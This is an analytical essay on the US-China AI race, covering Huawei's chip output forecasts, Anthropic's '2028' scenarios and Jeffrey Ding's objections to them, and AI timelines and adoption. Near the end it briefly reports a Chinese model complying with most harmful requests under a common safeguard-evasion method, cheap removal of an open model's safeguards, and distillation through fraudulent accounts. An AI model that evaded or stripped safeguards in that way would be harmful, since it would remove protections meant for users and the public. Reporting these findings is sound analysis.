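Somala and Bye are less optimistic about China's prospects around 2030 than *AI 2027* was. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until then, both in chip performance and in the compute it produces. For example, Huawei originally planned its Ascend 970 for late 2028, and Epoch AI expected it to come close to the peak performance of the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

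Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to almost 100 million in 2028, about doubling every year. At that rate, a company four years behind Nvidia would produce about a sixteenth as much.

The reasons for the gap should change over the period. On Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch AI puts the difference at almost 200 to 1 in 2026 and about 100 to 1 in 2028:

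| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | 197 times | 99 times |

CXMT is expanding quickly, so Huawei should have far more memory by 2028. But Nvidia will get much more computing power out of each gigabyte, which cancels most of the benefit. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sketches an optimistic case for 2030 in which Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than Nvidia will make in 2026.

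The forecast for 2028 leaves out chips without high-bandwidth memory, which make up half the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could keep making them, particularly for the early stage of answering a request, when a model reads the user's text and memory speed matters less. Epoch AI found no sign of this in Huawei's published plans, but Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists a 960PR for late 2027, which may be a successor to the 950PR. If it is, the gap in 2028 would be well below 100 to 1.

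Huawei has also moved up the first version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters, to early 2027. Epoch AI warned that Nvidia's advantage per chip would grow to 17.5 times in 2027, but it was comparing Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. If the 960 arrives on schedule with twice the 950's performance, as Huawei originally promised, the advantage would be only about 9 times. Somala and Bye took Huawei's new plans into account and still expected a lag of about four years.

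Earlier estimates of Huawei's production were too low. In July 2025 Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year, and Blablová and Rahman thought it might fall short. Epoch AI now believes it made 800,000. For 2026, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reported a plan to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each. That is a little over half of Epoch AI's current estimate for 2026. Much of the unexpected output depended on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, so it may not be repeated.

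American policy could still set back Chinese chip production. In August 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing advanced chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. In early 2025 Rhodium Group had identified this servicing as the main gap in the export controls. Without it, SMIC's and CXMT's machines would gradually wear out, unless Chinese engineers learned to maintain them. Goujon and colleagues warn that Beijing could retaliate by restricting tungsten, magnets and other materials that makers of chipmaking equipment need.

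The biggest uncertainty after 2030 is a technique that Huawei calls LogicFolding. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. It is starting with a phone chip in 2026, for which it reports a 54% increase in density, and expects to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack better dies two years before that Ascend chip.

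Stacking also makes the yield problem worse, because a two-layer chip works only if both dies work. If a factory bonds dies without knowing which ones work, a yield of 70% per die would give about half working stacks. At the 12% yield in Epoch AI's example of a full-sized AI die, only about one stack in 70 would work. Huawei will need much better yields, or a reliable way to select good dies before bonding, to make such chips in large numbers.

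## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and Jeffrey Ding's objections

Anthropic thinks AI might settle the contest before the 2030s, in which case better Chinese chips in that decade would come too late. In *2028*, released on 14 May 2026, the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028 and likens it to a "country of geniuses in a data center". It also wrote that policymakers' decisions in 2026 would determine the technology's future. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, answered about two weeks later that such forecasts have a poor record and that countries need far longer than two years to make use of a new technology.

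### A long American lead or a close race

Anthropic credits Chinese developers with talent but thinks they have stayed close mainly by smuggling or renting American chips and by distilling American models. It argues that Washington may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by blocking these workarounds.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, Washington has done this by 2028. American companies then release models as large an advance as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 and can find and exploit software flaws by itself. China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The world economy comes to depend on American AI, Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington can use its lead to bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade.

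In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China benefits more from AI anyway, because its AI+ programme has spread slightly weaker models faster through the economy and the armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across poorer countries. China can spare its own older chips for these data centres because it meets demand at home with American chips it has bought, smuggled or rented.

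Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which let it get more out of its chips. This cycle should speed up as AI does more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

An 11-fold compute gap is roughly the right size for the lead of one or two years that Anthropic wants. If Chinese compute tripled every year, Chinese developers would need 26 months to reach the present American level, or 13 months if their efficiency also tripled every year. But the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind despite the 16-fold gap in training compute, so chip controls alone would probably not produce that lead. American companies would also have to stop Chinese developers from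 copying their models.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic therefore wants Washington to prevent smuggling, close off foreign data centres and tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, including their servicing. It also wants a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and a way for American developers to share information about these attacks with each other and the government. Finally, it wants the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. Washington partly granted the first set of requests in November by restricting rentals abroad, and the delays that Z.ai and Moonshot are reportedly facing may be an early sign of the effect.

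All these measures would help Anthropic's business by leaving its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, making its models harder to copy and giving it government help in finding customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), complained that advising Washington on how to contain China was "clearly outside its lane", and noted that Anthropic had been recruiting geopolitical analysts.

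Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, and its figure for Huawei's output matches Epoch AI's. That interest is more likely to affect the claims nobody can yet check, such as how soon transformative AI will arrive and how quickly an army could use it. Ding's objections are to these claims. He also has a stake, since the slow spread of technology is a theme of his academic work.

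### Seven assumptions

In ChinAI, Ding, a regular churchgoer, compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions that he considered unfounded:

| Assumption Ding attributes to Anthropic | His main objection |
|---|---|
| The next two years decide the contest | People have been calling AGI two years away since 2017 |
| New capabilities spread almost at once | Earlier technologies of this kind took decades |
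| With similar models, China would win on adoption | China has been slower to adopt technologies such as cloud computing |
| The future holds either democratic or authoritarian AI | American and Chinese AI are intertwined, and Chinese technology need not spread repression |
| The Party would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos | The relevant Chinese law is unclear, and AI also helps defenders |
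| Chinese developers depend on large-scale distillation | A crackdown could hurt American developers |
| A close race makes developers less careful | A large American lead might not be safer |

Some of these claims are stronger than what Anthropic wrote. It described an ongoing contest with no finish line, which hardly fits the idea that the contest will be over in two years. But it also said the present may be a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", so Ding had some basis for attributing urgency to it.

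Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply, but it did answer two common objections in its paper. The first is that controls will push China into building its own chips. Anthropic replied that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls and had still left China far behind. Beijing therefore already wanted a chip industry, but the controls may still have sped up its development. The second objection is that a chip shortage will force Chinese developers to become more inventive. Anthropic thinks their inventions have not made up for the shortage so far. Neither answer addresses Ding's main point, which is about time.

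### If the effects take a decade

Ding accepts that controls may have short-term benefits but argues that their drawbacks come later. China may develop an independent advanced chip industry sooner, and suppliers may rearrange their supply chains so that future American controls cannot reach them. If AI starts to affect national power only after a decade or more, these later drawbacks would matter much more to the United States than the early benefits.

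Some invented numbers show how much depends on the date:

| | American compute advantage in 2028 | American compute advantage in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| No controls | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The controls greatly help the United States if AI changes the balance of power in 2028, but they will have weakened it if the change comes in 2038. Washington would also have lost the threat of an embargo, which China would have less reason to fear if it made its own chips.

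This reasoning assumes that an early lead fades, whereas Anthropic expects it to compound. If it does, the country ahead in 2028 might still be ahead in 2038, whatever happens to the chip industry in the meantime.

Ding's argument is also more persuasive about imposing chip controls than about keeping them. Beijing already limits imports of the H200, so lifting the controls now would be unlikely to persuade it to give up on Huawei. A long timetable might even be a reason to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, because they hold back a rival chip industry.

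### How close is transformative AI?

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that in 2026 or 2027 AI would be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028. He compares AGI to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away". The joke is slightly unfair, because AI that arrived in late 2027 would fit both forecasts.

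The evidence published since then mostly favours the short timetable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evaluation organisation METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

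These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests that required more judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

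The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts in November. Its earlier dates had moved in both directions:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, in *AI 2027* | Takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence | During 2027 |
| About the end of 2025 | AI that a company would value above all its programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would value above all its programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
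| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Ding's joke does not describe these forecasts well, because the date receded for a while and then came closer, and it is now about a year away. But forecasters who move a date by two years within twelve months could easily move it again.

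Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

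Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. That may be true, but the company whose timetable is in dispute still decided how much of the evidence others could see. METR also thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

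A ChinAI reader had complained in a comment that Ding was dismissive of self-improving AI, "one sentence aside". The November evidence makes this criticism stronger than it was in the spring, but does not establish that an intelligence explosion is coming. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. If it did, Chinese developers would probably feel the shortage first.

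Figures from everyday work at other companies are much less dramatic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark estimates of how long a task models can complete with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times the length found in practice at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. His figures imply that the models could reliably complete real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of Naam's critics have suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of both, but it has not released comparable data.

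Real work is full of vague instructions and missing information, so Naam's figures may reflect companies as much as models. That makes them more relevant to Ding, who is interested in what organisations can do with AI.

### From invention to use

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, eventually affect most of an economy. He examined more than ten and found that all spread slowly. In separate research, he found that electricity took decades to transform armies. Its largest effects were in communications, transport and logistics, not in striking new weapons.

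Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding traces the claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the time needed to develop and test equipment has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated how much AI the drones there use. Even if they haven't, updating the software on a drone that soldiers already fly is a small change compared with reorganising an army around AI. Graylin reports that American planners recently relied on a model that was 20 months old, which suggests how slowly a large military can adopt new AI.

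As an example of what slows people down, Ding cites three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and checking the results. Ding asks how long a whole economy would need to make similar adjustments.

A much larger study of programmers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), supports him. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by only 30%.

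Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that testing, review and decisions take 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (a gain of 180%), releases rise by 30%. Even if coding became instantaneous, they would rise by only 56%.

Software should be one of the easiest fields in which to adopt AI, so delays there suggest longer ones in hospitals and armies. But the study appeared in May 2026, before the strongest current models, and newer agents may take over more of the testing and review. That possibility is the best reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. An AI system as capable as a good engineer might redesign the factory where it is used, which an electric motor could not do. People would then slow adoption mainly where laws or managers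 required their approval.

Hacking is already an exception to slow diffusion, because an attacker does not have to reorganise anything. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anthropic's "weeks" may be about right for cyberattacks, even if Ding is right about most other military uses.

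### Would China win on adoption?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that if American and Chinese AI were equally good, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and might take a commanding lead. Similarly, in the close-race scenario in *2028*, China gets more out of slightly weaker models. Anthropic presents this as one possible future and attributes it to Beijing's AI+ programme, but such a programme does not guarantee that companies will use AI well.

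Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". China has strong cloud providers such as Alibaba, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. He also thinks the United States military probably leads the world in adopting cloud services through private companies. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between its military and civilian industries, although American officials often assume the opposite.

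Cloud computing is a useful comparison because many businesses get their AI through a cloud provider. But the evidence is indirect, since a company with its own servers can download an open model, and a factory may install a Chinese robot without buying any cloud services.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite Ding's book to show that wide use matters more than small improvements in models, but they disagree with him about China, arguing that it may be years ahead in deployment. China operates more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals. DeepSeek's models are in use at 260 hospitals. In one survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

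Most of this evidence concerns manufacturing, where China would have an advantage anyway. It has about 105 million factory workers, eight times as many as the United States, so it has more places to put robots. Trust should make adoption easier, but a person who trusts AI may still work for a company that has no use for it. Klaassen and McDonald also report that only 40% of American and European firms have integrated AI into their work, but they give no Chinese figure for comparison.

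China may well be ahead in factories and behind in office work, where language models are most useful. If so, Anthropic has little basis for expecting a general Chinese advantage in adoption, and Ding's cloud figures do not rule out an advantage in the industries Beijing cares about most. Slow American adoption would also be a problem for Anthropic's preferred scenario, because a 12- to 24-month lead would help little if companies take longer than that to change how they work.

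### American companies on Chinese models

Anthropic writes about an American "technology stack" competing with a Chinese one. A stack is everything an AI service needs, from the chips to the model and the software that runs it. Ding thinks this division is fanciful. His example is Perplexity, an American AI search company that lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove censorship.

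Two Republican House committee chairmen have since supplied much more evidence for Ding's point, though they drew the opposite conclusion from it. Their report of 20 November 2026 found that American businesses were already using Chinese open models widely because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen looked most closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

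Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Sales figures therefore exclude most of this use, and Anthropic may have underrated it in writing that businesses' adoption of Chinese open models lagged behind their adoption of closed ones.

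A Chinese company trained the model Airbnb uses, possibly on American chips and possibly with help from distillation, and an American company adapted it and runs it on servers in the United States. This mix makes it hard to divide future AI into American and Chinese, but it does not close the compute gap, because Airbnb is using American computing power.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. The comparison is imperfect, because DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, and Beijing cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded. Beijing could still stop companies from releasing new models, which would leave American businesses with models that worked but slowly fell behind. The House Homeland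 Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. They called for American models that companies can download and adapt. Such models would mean more competition for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

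Ding also objects to Anthropic's claim about political values. He cites scholars of internet governance who doubt that China can spread authoritarian rule by exporting infrastructure, just as the early internet did not make China, Russia or Iran democratic. For example, an Airbnb assistant that runs on Qwen does little to strengthen repression in the United States. But Anthropic's main fear is that AI could replace the police officers and censors on whom repression has always depended. That would be dangerous even if only governments that are already authoritarian used AI this way.

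### Hacking, copying and safety

Ding's remaining objections, which he puts in footnotes, are more tentative. He sees some truth in the claim that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese model like Mythos, because Chinese rules might require developers to report software flaws to the government. But it is unclear whom the rules cover, and one study casts doubt on whether the industry ministry could handle all the reports. Ding is also unconvinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Anthropic's own example supports his doubt, since the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

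In September 2026, five months after Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks at about Mythos's level. Because Zhipu published the weights, the Chinese government gained no lasting monopoly, though it may have had the model before everyone else. Criminals also gained access, and the House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

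Ding's objection on distillation is his weakest. He warns that Anthropic's broad language could lead to rules that hurt American developers, and says that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books, is a poor advocate for intellectual property. Both points may be fair, but neither shows that Chinese developers could do without distillation. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder.

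Anthropic argues that a close race would tempt companies to release models before properly testing their safety. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results as of 2025, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of harmful requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers are less careful, but Anthropic's argument depends on American developers being more careful with a longer lead, which the figures do not show.

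Ding cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which additional competitors increase the danger when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is higher. He also thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to win China's cooperation on safety, particularly if governments come to rely on features inside the chips to check what other countries are training. Anthropic wants a large lead before negotiating because it expects the lead to bring better terms. But the controls might have moved Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips by then, in which case American inspectors could use such features only if Beijing agreed to have Huawei build them in.
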